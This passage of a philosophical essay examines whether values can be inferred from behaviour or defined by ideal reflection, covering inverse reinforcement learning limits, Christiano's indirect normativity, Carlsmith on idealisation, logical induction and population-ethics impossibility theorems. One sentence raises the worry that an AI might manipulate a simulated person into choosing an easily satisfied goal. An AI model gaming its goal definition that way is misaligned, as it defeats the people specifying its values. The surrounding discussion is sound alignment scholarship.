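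Armstrong's later posts reply that there is no ready-made fact to find. According to *Normative assumptions: regret*, these assumptions are part of the definition of a person's reward function, not a way to discover a true one that already existed. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* compares this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal to treat a thing as if it had beliefs and desires when that helps to predict what it does. Armstrong instead ascribes preferences to people in order to satisfy those preferences. On this view, asking what the drinker wants already means asking which of the drinker's inclinations someone should serve. This is convincing for an alcoholic who longs both for a drink and to be sober, but less so for someone who prefers tea to coffee.

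*The Specification Trap* (2025) applies Hume's point to all systems that learn values from records of human choices. It also treats the assumption that values form a utility function as a normative commitment that people mistake for a modelling choice. If that is right, Armstrong and Mindermann's framework makes such a commitment before the observer considers any pair.

### Assuming that people are roughly rational

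In practice, nearly everyone who infers people's preferences assumes that people mostly act on them. The usual version is that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that they sometimes choose badly, but the worse an option is, the less often they choose it. Models built on this assumption often predict well, which might seem to confirm it.

Rawat and Rust give an example we can use to test that idea. Denmark taxes new cars very heavily and has seldom changed the rate, so there was little history to use in predicting the effect of a cut. Economists estimated Danish car owners' preferences from their choices under the existing tax, then calculated how the owners would respond to different taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would raise more revenue, cut carbon dioxide emissions and make most citizens better off.

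Suppose Denmark adopts the reform, and car sales, revenue and emissions all change as the model predicted. A second model could reverse every owner's preferences and assume that owners choose what they like least. It would make the same predictions, but it would imply that the reform made most citizens worse off. Everyone would rightly reject the second model, but not because of its predictions. Rawat and Rust point out that economists who only summarise behaviour don't need to assume rationality. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly warns that fitting a model to people's preferences is not an analysis of their welfare unless the fitted reward has a structural interpretation.

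The assumption that people are roughly rational is good, but it can be wrong in particular cases. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes noisy rationality can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. An observer who thinks the student overvalues immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

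Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data by training a neural network to imitate it, using simulated people moving around a grid. They assumed that each person planned the same way in similar situations. This assumption wasn't enough, because a person who always chose the worst option would also be consistent. They therefore also had to assume either that people were close to optimal or that the observer already knew the rewards for some tasks. Learning the planner gave better results than assuming the wrong bias, but the loss from the network's inaccuracies was larger than this gain.

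Even with the right general model of irrationality, we may not be able to infer a person's values from their choices. Suppose another person always takes a second drink, which gives them 6 units of pleasure tonight. Perhaps the hangover takes away 8 units tomorrow, but they give tomorrow only half its proper weight, so they count the loss as 4. Or perhaps they weigh tomorrow correctly and the hangover reduces their pleasure by only 4 units. They drink in both cases, but a friend might hide the bottle only in the first. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves that without further restrictions, a researcher can't determine from choices how much less weight people give to the future. Whatever weights the researcher picks, some set of preferences will explain the choices.

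We would learn more if this person asked a friend each morning to lock the drinks cabinet. That would suggest that they do undervalue the next day in the evening. But it would also mean that they want one thing in the morning and another in the evening, and if we call the evening choice the mistake, we are favouring what they want in the morning.

Skalse and Abate (2024) doubt that any realistic model of human behaviour will ever be completely correct. Their paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore works out exactly which departures from the standard models would lead to false conclusions about the reward. This is useful to someone who already accepts a standard model as nearly right, but it can't justify choosing that model over its reverse.

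### Asking people

People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is making a mistake. For example, almost nobody thinks that a high social security number is a good reason to value chocolate more. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorem applies to human observers too, so people who agree must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. An artificial observer could use these assumptions by predicting whom people would call irrational and accepting those judgements.

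As in the prejudiced town, the result would be only as good as the people consulted. In 1851 the American physician Samuel Cartwright classified running away as a mental illness of enslaved people. An observer who relied on slaveholders' opinions might have concluded that people who fled slavery didn't really want to be free.

Saying "I've had enough" is also an action and belongs to the drinker's policy like any other, so asking the drinker does not settle what they value. *Normative assumptions: regret* gives the example of someone who receives either a sword or an iPhone at random, and says they are happy if it is the sword and unhappy if it is the iPhone. If we assume that such remarks reveal what a person values, this person prefers the sword. They may still be perfectly irrational, because they may have wanted to lie about their preference and failed.

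More observations do help once we have made the assumption about remarks. Suppose the person can also act to improve their chances of getting the sword, and always does so. The view that the person is irrational about speaking now requires a planner that is rational about getting swords but irrational about talking. That planner takes longer to describe, so a preference for simplicity now favours the sensible explanation.

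But the assumption is not always true. People thank relatives for presents they dislike, and heavy drinkers say they could stop whenever they wanted. We could ask people which of their remarks are sincere, but we would also have to make an assumption about their answers. Armstrong accepts that the assumption about regret only partly defines what people value.

Looking inside the person's head might avoid the need to trust what they say. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob with a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob is betting very confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his confidence that she will probably lose. If we could read the program she follows, we could see which estimate she uses. But brains have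 no labels, and even in a labelled program we would have to know that the part called "chance of winning" really represents that.

A normative assumption can be much shorter than the values it picks out. *Normative assumptions need not be complex* describes a short rule that searches an agent's program for one part that scores histories and another that uses those scores to choose actions. The rule then treats the scores as the agent's reward. The scoring part could be millions of bits long. The rule finds nothing in a human brain, though Armstrong hopes for a more elaborate rule that would work on one. Somebody would still have to decide whether the scoring part it found represented what the person values or, say, a craving they would like to lose.

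### Results from 2026

Recent theorems about *identifiability*, which give conditions under which data determine a unique answer, only seem to contradict Armstrong and Mindermann. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) considers people who may hold false beliefs about their options and have to decide how much attention to give them before choosing. In the simplest case, their choices determine some of their preferences whatever they believe. The other preferences are harder to recover if the researcher doesn't know the beliefs, but a researcher who has recovered all the preferences can also work out the beliefs. Behaviour can therefore reveal one type of error, false beliefs, such as a drinker's belief that the second glass is alcohol-free when it isn't. This result assumes *rational inattention*, meaning that people use their limited attention as well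 as they can, given what they want and believe.

Other results also rest on assumptions about rationality. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), which infers rewards from how people play against each other, assumes that some players are at least approximately optimal. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem that even when an agent is known to be noisily rational, its behaviour determines its reward only up to a *potential*. A potential is a quantity attached to each situation that the agent in effect gains on arriving and loses on leaving, so it doesn't affect the agent's choices. Unlike the reversal of signs, this ambiguity never changes which policy is best in the environment where the agent was observed.

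Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, examines a weaker version of the assumption. People often train AI systems by choosing the better of two answers. The standard method treats an even split as a sign that the answers are equally good, even though one may be much better in a way that readers seldom notice. In Xing's model, a person's tendency to choose an answer depends on how much better it is, multiplied by how much attention they pay, plus a default such as a liking for longer answers. If both attention and defaults can vary freely, any set of values fits any set of choices, because the defaults can account for any remaining difference. The defaults play the same role as the planner that ignores reward functions in the proof of Theorem 1.

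Xing also finds that choices can refute some assumptions. In 15,001 votes comparing pairs of language models, there were more circular patterns, in which A tends to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A, than chance would explain. Noisily rational voters who all followed a single score for each model would be very unlikely to produce so many. Uneven attention would explain the patterns, though Xing notes that they could also come from pooling different voters and questions. The votes are evidence against one combination of planner and reward function, but they don't show which of the remaining combinations is correct.

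Xing suggests recording how long people take to decide. In an experiment with 25 participants and 31,854 trials, people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice gives almost no information about the size of the difference, but response times do give some. The researchers could check this because they had set the angles. Nobody sets how much better one outcome is than another, so anyone who uses response times to measure values has to assume that a quick decision indicates a large difference there too.

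## Defining the right answer as the result of ideal reflection

People make mistakes, so nobody can infer a person's values from their behaviour without first deciding what counts as a mistake. One response is to leave that decision to the person after ideal reflection, which involves more thought than anyone manages in a lifetime. On this approach, the right answer to a normative question is whatever that person, or humanity as a whole, would conclude after such reflection. A theory of prediction can then work on the question, because what a mind would conclude under given conditions depends on how the mind works, and observations provide evidence about that.

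If we accept the definition, step 3 of the numbered argument fails, as it does on Hume's definition of virtue. Ideal reflection is also supposed to answer the objection that Hume's spectators sometimes approve of the wrong things, by correcting the spectators before they judge.

The most detailed versions come from research on AI safety. *Indirect normativity*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the term as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example as what a rational agent would value in ideal conditions, instead of writing them down. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) recommended theories of this type for machines.

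### From a wish to a number

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed in 2004 that a superintelligent AI should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. He starts with the example of a man who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. If the man asks for box A but the diamond is in box B, his decision is for box A and his volition is for box B.

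Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what they would want if they knew more, had thought for longer and were more like the person they wish to be. A man who wants revenge on a rival family might give up the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to a civilisation. A woman who wants to ban green shoes for the public good might drop the plan if she saw how much of her motive was bitterness towards the people who wear them. People would not all end up wanting the same things, so the AI would act only where humanity's extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky adds that the AI should extrapolate those wishes in the way people would wish it to.

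In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI researcher Paul Christiano tried to replace this kind of description with a mathematical definition. His summary in the discussion *What is paul-boxing?* gives two main ideas, which are to model a person by the simplest program that fits their observed behaviour and to see what that person would do in a favourable environment.

1. Record what a person sees and hears over some period, x, and what they say and do, y.
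2. Let H be the simplest program that produces y when given x.
3. Write a program E that simulates a favourable place to think, such as a safe room with a very powerful computer.
4. Let H think inside E until it reports a number, V = E(H).
5. Give the AI the goal of making V as large as possible.

Nobody would run this program, which might have to simulate centuries of thought. V is still well defined, just as a digit of pi is before anyone has calculated it, and an AI could estimate V without running the program.

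An AI could raise V, even though the program takes no input and always returns the same number, because the simulated person can define V in terms of the real world. They can describe a universe that contains the AI's own program and let V be a score for how things go there. The AI's decisions then help to determine V, as any step in a calculation helps to determine the result. One worry at the time was that the AI might find decisions that would lead the simulated person to choose a goal that is easy to satisfy. The simulated person can partly guard against this by settling the definition without examining what the AI would do.

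*Indirect decision theory*, another essay by Christiano, has a simpler formula, which scores each possible world w:

U(w) = how good I would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection

The AI then takes the action with the highest expected score. Suppose it has to decide whether to push the large man off the footbridge on behalf of a woman called Nora, who has no settled view. The scores for pushing and not pushing, which are invented for this example, depend on whether reflection would lead Nora to conclude that killing someone as a means is forbidden or that the AI should save the greater number.

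| Action | Score if Nora would accept the ban | Score if Nora would accept the head count |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Leave him alone | 0.9 | 0.2 |

If the AI assigns the ban a probability of 0.6, pushing has an expected score of 0.46 and leaving him alone has 0.62, so it leaves him alone. It then learns from records of Nora's conversations that she tends to give up a rule when enough lives are at stake, and lowers the probability to 0.4. Pushing now has an expected score of 0.64 and leaving him alone has 0.48, so it pushes. An ordinary observation has changed the AI's answer to a normative question. No observation could do this for the two theories of welfare, because they shared a world model.

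The two proposals differ in more than precision.

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Whose reflection | All of humanity's | That of the person modelled |
| How the AI extrapolates | Predicts what people with more knowledge and self-control would want | Estimates what a model of the person would report from a specified environment |
| What happens when wishes conflict | The AI acts only where they agree | The person in the simulation has to resolve the conflict |
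| What the designers must choose | Which improvements count | Which person, which environment and when to stop |

Christiano's version avoids the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann proved. The drinker who wants to stop and the perfectly irrational drinker who wants to go on behave identically in every situation, so they would report the same number from the same room, and nobody has to separate their wants from their mistakes. But people can still make mistakes in the room, and a perfectly irrational drinker would report the lowest number for the outcome they want most. The definition therefore makes the normative assumption that what people report from such a room is what they value. Christiano didn't consider the proposal an adequate way of controlling an AI, but he thought it was the first precise goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences.

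### Which reflection counts?

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the theory of value behind both proposals, which he calls *idealising subjectivism*. This theory holds that something is valuable for a person if and only if, and because, they would care about it after some process of idealisation. The word "because" separates this theory from moral realism. A moral realist could agree that ideal people would care about exactly the valuable things, but would say that these people detect value that was already there.

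Idealising subjectivism is appealing partly because it allows that people can be wrong about their own values. In one of Carlsmith's cases, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is an unconscious robot. More information would correct him. Giovanni, however, believes that he must not let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that he may buy the suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and that the two situations don't differ morally. He has to give up one of these beliefs, but he could know every fact about suits and children without learning which. Carlsmith suspects that the theory attracts people partly because they mistake cases like Giovanni's for cases like Alfred's.

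Carlsmith contrasts people with an imaginary robot that has "maximise paperclips!" written in a slot in its program. Engineers could make the robot far more intelligent and check at each stage that the slot had not changed. People have no such slot, and their values are whatever the idealisation produces, so nobody can check the procedure by asking whether it preserved them.

Suppose a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic regularly turns its readers into egoists. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that it would do the same to them. Whether they end up valuing only their own interests or other people's too depends on whether ideal reflection includes reading the book. A rule against influences that would work whatever their message, as a drug might, would still allow the novel, which changes readers through what it says. It would also exclude the attachment people form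 to whatever town they grow up in, which few of them think illegitimate.

Full information is the most natural candidate for an idealisation that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Carlsmith objects that a being with full information would need a mind vastly larger than a human one. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, which wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, for reasons his present brain can't grasp. He could instead create a world of happy puppies, whose appeal he can see. He finds it unclear whether the being has discovered something precious or has become an alien. Similarly, we would not decide whether to put down a dog by asking what the dog would want if it had a galaxy-sized brain.

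The order in which people have experiences might also affect the values they end up with. Someone who reads the novel before falling in love may end up with different values than someone who reads it afterwards, even if both eventually have every experience. A fully informed person would also still have to resolve conflicts like Giovanni's. If they should do this by reflective equilibrium, somebody has to decide how much simplicity should count against fit, as in the computer models. Carlsmith considers the suggestion that we use whatever balance works best in physics or mathematics, where we can check the results. He asks why we should apply a method we trust for its accuracy to a subject where, on this theory, there is nothing to be accurate about.

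Another option is to use the idealisation that the person already prefers, as Yudkowsky does in part by asking what we would want if we were more like the people we wish to be. But people are as conflicted about who they wish to be as about everything else. This option also gives desires about desires priority over other desires, and nobody has explained why they should have it. For example, if a woman wants her colleague to fail but wishes she didn't, this option would follow her wish. It would also oblige us to accept the choice of someone who prefers to settle their beliefs early and never learn anything that might disturb them.

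Saying that such a person would choose differently if they were more ideal is circular unless we specify which ideal. Requiring that an idealisation approve of itself excludes very little. Carlsmith points out that someone who brainwashed a person into maximising paperclips could make them regard the brainwashing as enlightenment. Specifying a definite process doesn't remove the difficulty either. If the standard is what ten copies of a person would conclude after thinking for a thousand years, one can always ask why not a hundred copies and a million years.

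These worries would matter much less if every reasonable procedure gave the same answer, and Carlsmith allows that this might happen. Even if it doesn't, he expects hardly any of his possible ideal selves to favour torturing cats or eating as many bricks as possible, which is a fair point against anyone who says that idealisation excludes nothing. But suppose that 55 of a hundred reasonable ways to idealise Nora would end with the ban and 45 with the head count. Even if a perfect predictor gave us these figures, we would still have to decide whether to count the hundred equally, follow the majority, or trust the few that seem wisest. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Christiano suggests idealising in small steps, with each slightly improved version of ourselves choosing the next step. He thinks we can often trust that version to choose, but he grants that even the simplest steps depend on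 judgements of value.

### Why obey the result?

A more basic complaint comes from David Enoch, a realist, who in 2005 questioned the point of idealising when there is no independent fact to match. He used the example of an ideal judge of the time, whom people trust because good eyesight and a working clock make the judge's answers match the actual time. Without an independent fact, it is unclear why we should prefer a calm person's conclusions to an angry person's. According to *The despair of normative realism bot*, another essay by Carlsmith, the most demanding type of realist believes in normative facts beyond anything science describes. Such a realist can say that a man whose ideal self would be cruel has a corrupt ideal self, whereas idealising subjectivism implies that cruelty is valuable for him.

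*Constructivists*, who hold that a suitable procedure makes normative answers right, reply that nothing else could. Present opinion can't, because people's opinions conflict and include mistakes they would admit to themselves. Facts independent of everyone's attitudes could make answers right only if such facts existed and we could find them, and Street's argument about evolution gives us reason to doubt that we could. That leaves whatever follows from our own values when we think them through. This seems a good answer to someone who demands a further fact, but it is a weaker answer to Nora, who wants to know which of the hundred procedures to follow, because it would apply equally well to all of them.

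Carlsmith accepts neither position as it stands. He imagines someone with full information who believes that the good is whatever they would think good given full information, and who wonders whether pleasure is good. On their theory, the answer depends on whether they would think so given full information. Since they already have full information, it depends on whether they think so now, which is what they are trying to decide. They have to make up their mind, and no forecast of their decision can do that for them. Carlsmith concludes that people partly create their values by choosing, and that their possible ideal selves are advisers whom they may overrule. To a friend who worried that his own ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith answers that he is free to reject that self.

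One might still adopt ideal reflection as a working policy. If ideal people would converge on independent moral truths, following the policy would lead us to them. If they might miss those truths, it is still the best anyone can do. If idealising subjectivism is correct, it can't go wrong. Carlsmith once found this argument attractive but came to doubt it because it assumes there is one well-defined thing called "doing your idealisation", the same assumption that troubles Nora.

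### A process that may never finish

Defining the right answer as the result of reflection assumes that reflection has a result. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Wei Dai compares philosophy to a *General Turing Machine*, a type of computer that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described. Unlike an ordinary program, which prints its answer and stops, a General Turing Machine can keep editing its answer. It solves a problem if it makes only finitely many edits and the last one leaves the correct answer, even if it never stops running.

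Suppose we ask such a machine whether some program will ever finish. It writes "no", starts running the program, and changes the answer to "yes" if the program finishes. It always ends up with the correct answer, but while it shows "no", nobody can tell whether the answer will change. Dai thinks philosophy is similar, because people keep changing their minds in response to new arguments and never know whether they have reached the right answer.

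In the machine's case, whether the program finishes is a fact that makes one answer correct, but if ideal reflection defines what is right, the final answer is correct because it is final. If Nora switches between the ban and the head count every hundred years forever, she has no final answer and the definition gives no result. Christiano's program would give a result because it has to report a number at some point, but the result would depend on the deadline. Simulations of 550 and 650 years would lead the AI to opposite goals. Christiano's approach is to let reflection run until one expects it to have settled, which works only if it does settle.

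Dai also explains why it would be hard to build a copy of this process from records of people's behaviour. He divides philosophical reasoning into three parts: people propose new ideas and arguments, they evaluate existing ones, and the experience changes them internally in ways that affect how they do both in future. A machine could perhaps learn to evaluate arguments from examples, but good new ideas are rare, so it would have little data for learning to propose them. The internal change is a *hidden state*, which records of behaviour don't show.

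Suppose Nora has heard ten objections to the ban, answered them all and kept her view. Two programs, whose lengths are made up for this example, fit this record.

| Model of Nora | Length (bits) | Objections 1 to 10 | Objection 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She answers every objection | 1,000 | Keeps the ban | Keeps the ban |
| Each objection adds to an unspoken doubt | 1,010 | Keeps the ban | Gives it up |

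Christiano's definition selects the first program because it is simpler, and Solomonoff's weights favour it by 2¹⁰ (1,024) to 1. If the real Nora has the doubt, the person in the simulated room will be somebody else. Christiano argues that models of people are easier to get right than they seem, because a slightly wrong model soon makes a false prediction. That is true of errors that show up in the record. Two more recorded objections would expose this error, but centuries of reflection will always go far beyond any record.

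This is a problem about induction, not the normativity gap, since there is a fact about what Nora would do and a scan of her brain might reveal it. A commenter on Dai's post suggested building better and better models of philosophical reasoning, and trusting them once they agreed with one another and with human reasoning not used to train them. Dai answered that the models might all fail on classes of problem that nobody had yet recognised and so nobody would think to test. He prefers to understand philosophical reasoning well enough to specify it or, failing that, to protect the people who do it by giving them a safe environment with no time pressure, where they could decide for themselves when to hand anything over to machines.

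### Cases that past judgements don't cover

Dai hopes people can extend their ideas to unfamiliar situations in a principled way, and perhaps a correct one. In an essay of January 2026, Carlsmith doubts that there is always a correct way. Philosophers often take a concept that people apply confidently to familiar cases and ask how it applies to strange ones, which in statistical terms means going beyond the data on which they learned it. Carlsmith's example is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People with different values will disagree, but so may people who start from the same values and extend them differently, and it isn't clear that existing moral practice has one correct extension.

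Carlsmith notes that there is no feedback in ethics to show which extension is correct. Someone who forecasts events decades away can practise on shorter-term forecasts and check the results, but a philosopher can only observe which views people come to agree on, and those views may be wrong.

People may still care a lot which extension gets chosen. Carlsmith suggests that they might favour a way of reasoning because it is theirs, even if they don't think it objectively correct and can't describe it. If so, teaching a machine to do ethics would be more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it physics. People may also reason differently from one another, so someone would have to choose whose way to teach. Sometimes the choice of extension matters little. If a self-replicating pattern in a computer is a borderline case of life, for example, it probably also has less of whatever makes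 life matter. Carlsmith's worrying example is manipulation, because people will have to decide what counts as manipulation by machines that can influence them in ways they don't understand.

The example of pigs shows a problem with defining the right answer as the result of ideal reflection. If Nora's values have no unique extension, the number her simulation outputs will depend partly on accidents, such as which argument she considered first. Even a perfectly accurate prediction of that number could reflect those accidents.

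### Learning the standards too

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, thinks it is a mistake to search for one final procedure. What a person should do depends on their goals and beliefs, but someone could reasonably doubt any complete list of these, and any rule for turning the list into a decision. Demski argues that an account of what people ought to do has no natural stopping point, whereas a description of what they actually do can stop at their behaviour or their brains. There is only a process of revision, in which any particular conclusion can be revised, including conclusions about what makes a process of revision legitimate.

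Demski therefore wants a learner that accepts feedback at every level and treats none of it as final. Suppose people tell the learner that it is wrong to use the patient in Room 306 and wrong to push the man off the footbridge. If it assumes that these verdicts are independent and each 80 per cent reliable, together they multiply the odds for the ban by 16. People then add that the verdicts are less reliable than that, because the order of the cases influenced them. If the learner lowers the figure to 60 per cent, the verdicts multiply the odds by only 2.25. A later message might persuade it that the comment about order was exaggerated. The learner thus uses later comments to reinterpret earlier feedback. It could treat ideal reflection in the same way, as one useful but imperfect guide, and take account of people's warnings that anyone who thinks for a thousand years may go mad.

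This could go on forever, and adding a top level to supervise the others would only raise the question of what supervises it. Demski's remedy is a level that also supervises itself. Two kinds of infinite number illustrate the difference. An infinite position in a queue always has another position after it, just as there is always a higher level to add, but the size of an infinite collection doesn't increase when we add one more member.

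Critics object that any learner precise enough to build has fixed rules, so there are things it can't change its mind about. Demski accepts this but thinks the rules can restrict the learner very little. A computer's hardware is fixed, but the computer can run any program. Solomonoff induction is flexible too, but it can never learn that it should stop weighing hypotheses by Bayes' rule. Demski wants something between the two that could learn better ways of choosing hypotheses.

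This is a more convincing picture of moral learning than a single act of ideal reflection, because it doesn't require anyone to choose the right idealisation in advance. But it may not explain where the first standard comes from. Petersen (2020) points out in *Machines learning values* that a system seems to need a further standard to judge one supposedly final value against another. Demski's learner can revise its starting standard, but that standard determines how it interprets the first piece of feedback.

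The learner that Demski wants needs the normative assumption that people mostly mean what they say before it can interpret any feedback. A learner that took everything people said to mean the opposite would conclude that pushing the man is right when they said it was wrong, and that it had understood them perfectly when they said it had misunderstood. It would treat their comments on how to take corrections the same way, and would reconsider only if someone told it, falsely, that it was reading them correctly. Evolution and upbringing give people a starting point of this kind. A machine's designers would have to choose one for it, using standards they already had.

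## Mathematics, a subject tested without observation

No observation shows how reliable intuitions are, which weights reflective equilibrium should use, or how long ideal reflection should last. The fact that nobody can observe right and wrong does not by itself put ethics in trouble, because mathematicians routinely settle questions about numbers, which nobody can observe either.

Mathematicians test claims by proof. A *formal proof* is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom (a starting assumption) or follows from earlier sentences by a fixed rule. Published proofs are looser, and the mathematician Avner Ash and the philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane describe them as arguments that convince experts that a formal proof exists (Ash and Clarke-Doane (2023), in *Intuition and Observation*). Computers did part of the proof that four colours are enough to give neighbouring regions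 on any flat map different colours. No human can check the whole proof by hand, yet hardly anyone denies that the theorem follows.

### A market in unproved sentences

Until mathematicians prove a claim, they have only a degree of confidence in it, and standard probability theory handles such confidence badly. Under that theory, if one claim implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Logicians count an implication as true whenever its conclusion is true, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. A perfect Bayesian must then be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without calculating it. Solomonoff induction also assumes that the predictor knows every logical truth.

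*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents stands for a probability of 75 per cent. Every day a *deductive process* publishes more theorems, much as mathematicians might add checked proofs to a database. Traders are computer programs that buy and sell shares based on the prices.

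Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader buys one share a day, and the theorem is proved on day 10. By the end of day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, the most it can ever lose. After 100 days it has paid $50 for shares worth $100, and its profit keeps growing. A trader *exploits* the market if it can gain without limit while risking only a limited loss. The prices form a *logical inductor* if no trader that runs reasonably fast can exploit the market.

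Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can compute such prices for any deductive process. The algorithm combines more and more traders into one and sets each day's prices so that the combined trader doesn't trade. Prices that achieve this are guaranteed to exist only if traders respond gradually to prices. Consider a sentence that is true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought it below 50 cents and sold it otherwise would trade at every price. If the trader instead reduced its buying smoothly as the price rose, it would stop trading at some price.

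A logical inductor can be right long before a proof appears. If a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the market eventually learns to price "the output for input *n* is 0, 1 or 2" close to $1 by day *n*, even if no proof covers every input and running the program on that input would take a million days. If the price stayed low, a trader could profit by buying the shares and waiting. For distant digits of π that no fast program can predict, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents. These guarantees hold only in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical.

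Published theorems provide the feedback that the next digit provides in Solomonoff induction. Each one fixes what some shares are worth, so some traders gain and others lose. But the axioms neither prove nor refute some sentences. The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of decimals. Logicians have shown that the standard axioms for sets, called ZFC, can neither prove nor refute it, provided those axioms are consistent. Because no theorem ever decides such a sentence, its price settles strictly between $0 and $1.

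### What would pay out in ethics?

One possible way to test moral claims without observation is to derive them from agreed axioms. We could write moral sentences in a formal language and let the deductive process publish whatever follows from a list of moral principles. Garrabrant and colleagues' theorem applies here because it covers any deductive process. If the axioms forbid killing someone as a means, the price of "the doctor ought to cut up the patient in Room 306" falls to $0. If they instead require saving the greater number, the price rises to $1. Traders can't exploit either market, given the theorems its deductive process publishes. With neither axiom, the price settles between $0 and $1, at a level the axioms don't determine.

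Such a market could still help supporters of the head count by estimating how likely their principle is to have some awful consequence that nobody has yet derived. Much of moral philosophy consists of finding such consequences. But the market would take the principle as given. Its prices would depend on the list of axioms, just as the results for the two theories of welfare depended on the choice of reference machine, and more trading won't correct the axioms.

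Consistency is a more neutral candidate, because supporters of rival principles all accept that a theory must not contradict itself. It rules out few theories when each is checked alone. The ban and the head count are each consistent, and so is the theory that reverses every verdict of the ban. Consistency rules out more when people want to keep several principles at once.

### Principles that can't all be true

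*Population ethics* asks how to rank outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The philosopher Derek Parfit coined the term *Repugnant Conclusion* for the claim that for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population whose members have lives barely worth living would be better. Most people want to reject this claim. *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* (Thomas, 2016) gives a short proof that it follows from two principles that look harmless.

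According to *Egalitarian Dominance*, if two populations are the same size and everyone within each has equal welfare, the one with higher welfare is better. According to *Quantity*, enough extra people can make up for a slight fall in everyone's welfare, as long as their lives are still worth living. Suppose an excellent life is at level 20, a neutral one is at 0, and doubling the population always makes up for a fall of one level. (The numbers are invented, and realistic steps would be much smaller.) Then two million people at level 19 are at least as good as one million at level 20, four million at level 18 are at least as good as that, and so on. After 18 steps, about 262 billion people live at level 2. By Egalitarian Dominance, the same number at level 3 would be better still, so 262 billion lives barely worth living are better than a million excellent ones.

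Some philosophers respond by accepting the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, makes that response harder by proving that no ranking of populations can meet all five of these conditions.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Egalitarian Dominance | Of two equally large populations, one whose members are all equally well off, and better off than anyone in the other, is better |
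| General Non-Extreme Priority | Raising enough people from lives barely worth living to excellent ones makes up for a slight loss to one person |
| Non-Elitism | Raising enough worse-off people to just below one person's level makes up for lowering that person to the same level |
| Weak Non-Sadism | There is some number of terrible lives such that adding any number of lives worth living is at least as good as adding them |
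| Weak Quality Addition | Adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives along with any number of lives barely worth living |

Someone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion can still find the last condition compelling, because it concerns terrible suffering. Total utilitarianism violates this condition, since it implies that enough lives barely worth living outweigh any amount of agony.

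A market can illustrate the kind of evidence such a theorem provides. Suppose a share in each of the five conditions pays $1 if that condition is true and trades at 90 cents. Suppose also that the market takes for granted that "better than" is *transitive*, so that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Once the theorem appears, a trader can sell one share in each condition for $4.50 in total and will pay out at most $4, because at least one condition is false. The prices must therefore fall until they add up to $4 or less. All five could fall to 80 cents, or four could stay at 90 while the fifth falls to 40. The theorem doesn't determine how the fall is divided among the conditions.

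People choose between these options by their judgements about cases. *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023) describes a computer proof that the premises of a related paradox of Parfit's are inconsistent. It also cites the philosopher Larry Temkin's proposal to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by giving up transitivity. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions without Dropping Standard* (2025) sets aside an objection based on another version of the Repugnant Conclusion, partly because that version isn't clearly counterintuitive. Simon Knutsson disputes that a satisfactory theory must meet conditions like Arrhenius's. Some people, for example, deny that happiness can make up for someone else's suffering. Knutsson attributes most disagreement about what counts as satisfactory to differences in judgements, intuitions and background ideas.

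Proof did settle one dispute here, when Thomas found a mistake in Arrhenius's argument for this theorem. Arrhenius had claimed to derive an unwelcome conclusion with a single background population, but Thomas could derive it only with one that depends on the number of terrible lives and how terrible they are. Anyone who follows the steps can see the mistake, whatever they think about population size.

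### Where axioms come from

Mathematicians also need reasons to accept their axioms. The philosopher Bertrand Russell hoped to derive mathematics from self-evident laws of logic, but found he needed assumptions that hardly anyone thought self-evident. He concluded in 1907 that we believe the axioms because their consequences seem true. Ash and Clarke-Doane point out that this is the method of reflective equilibrium.

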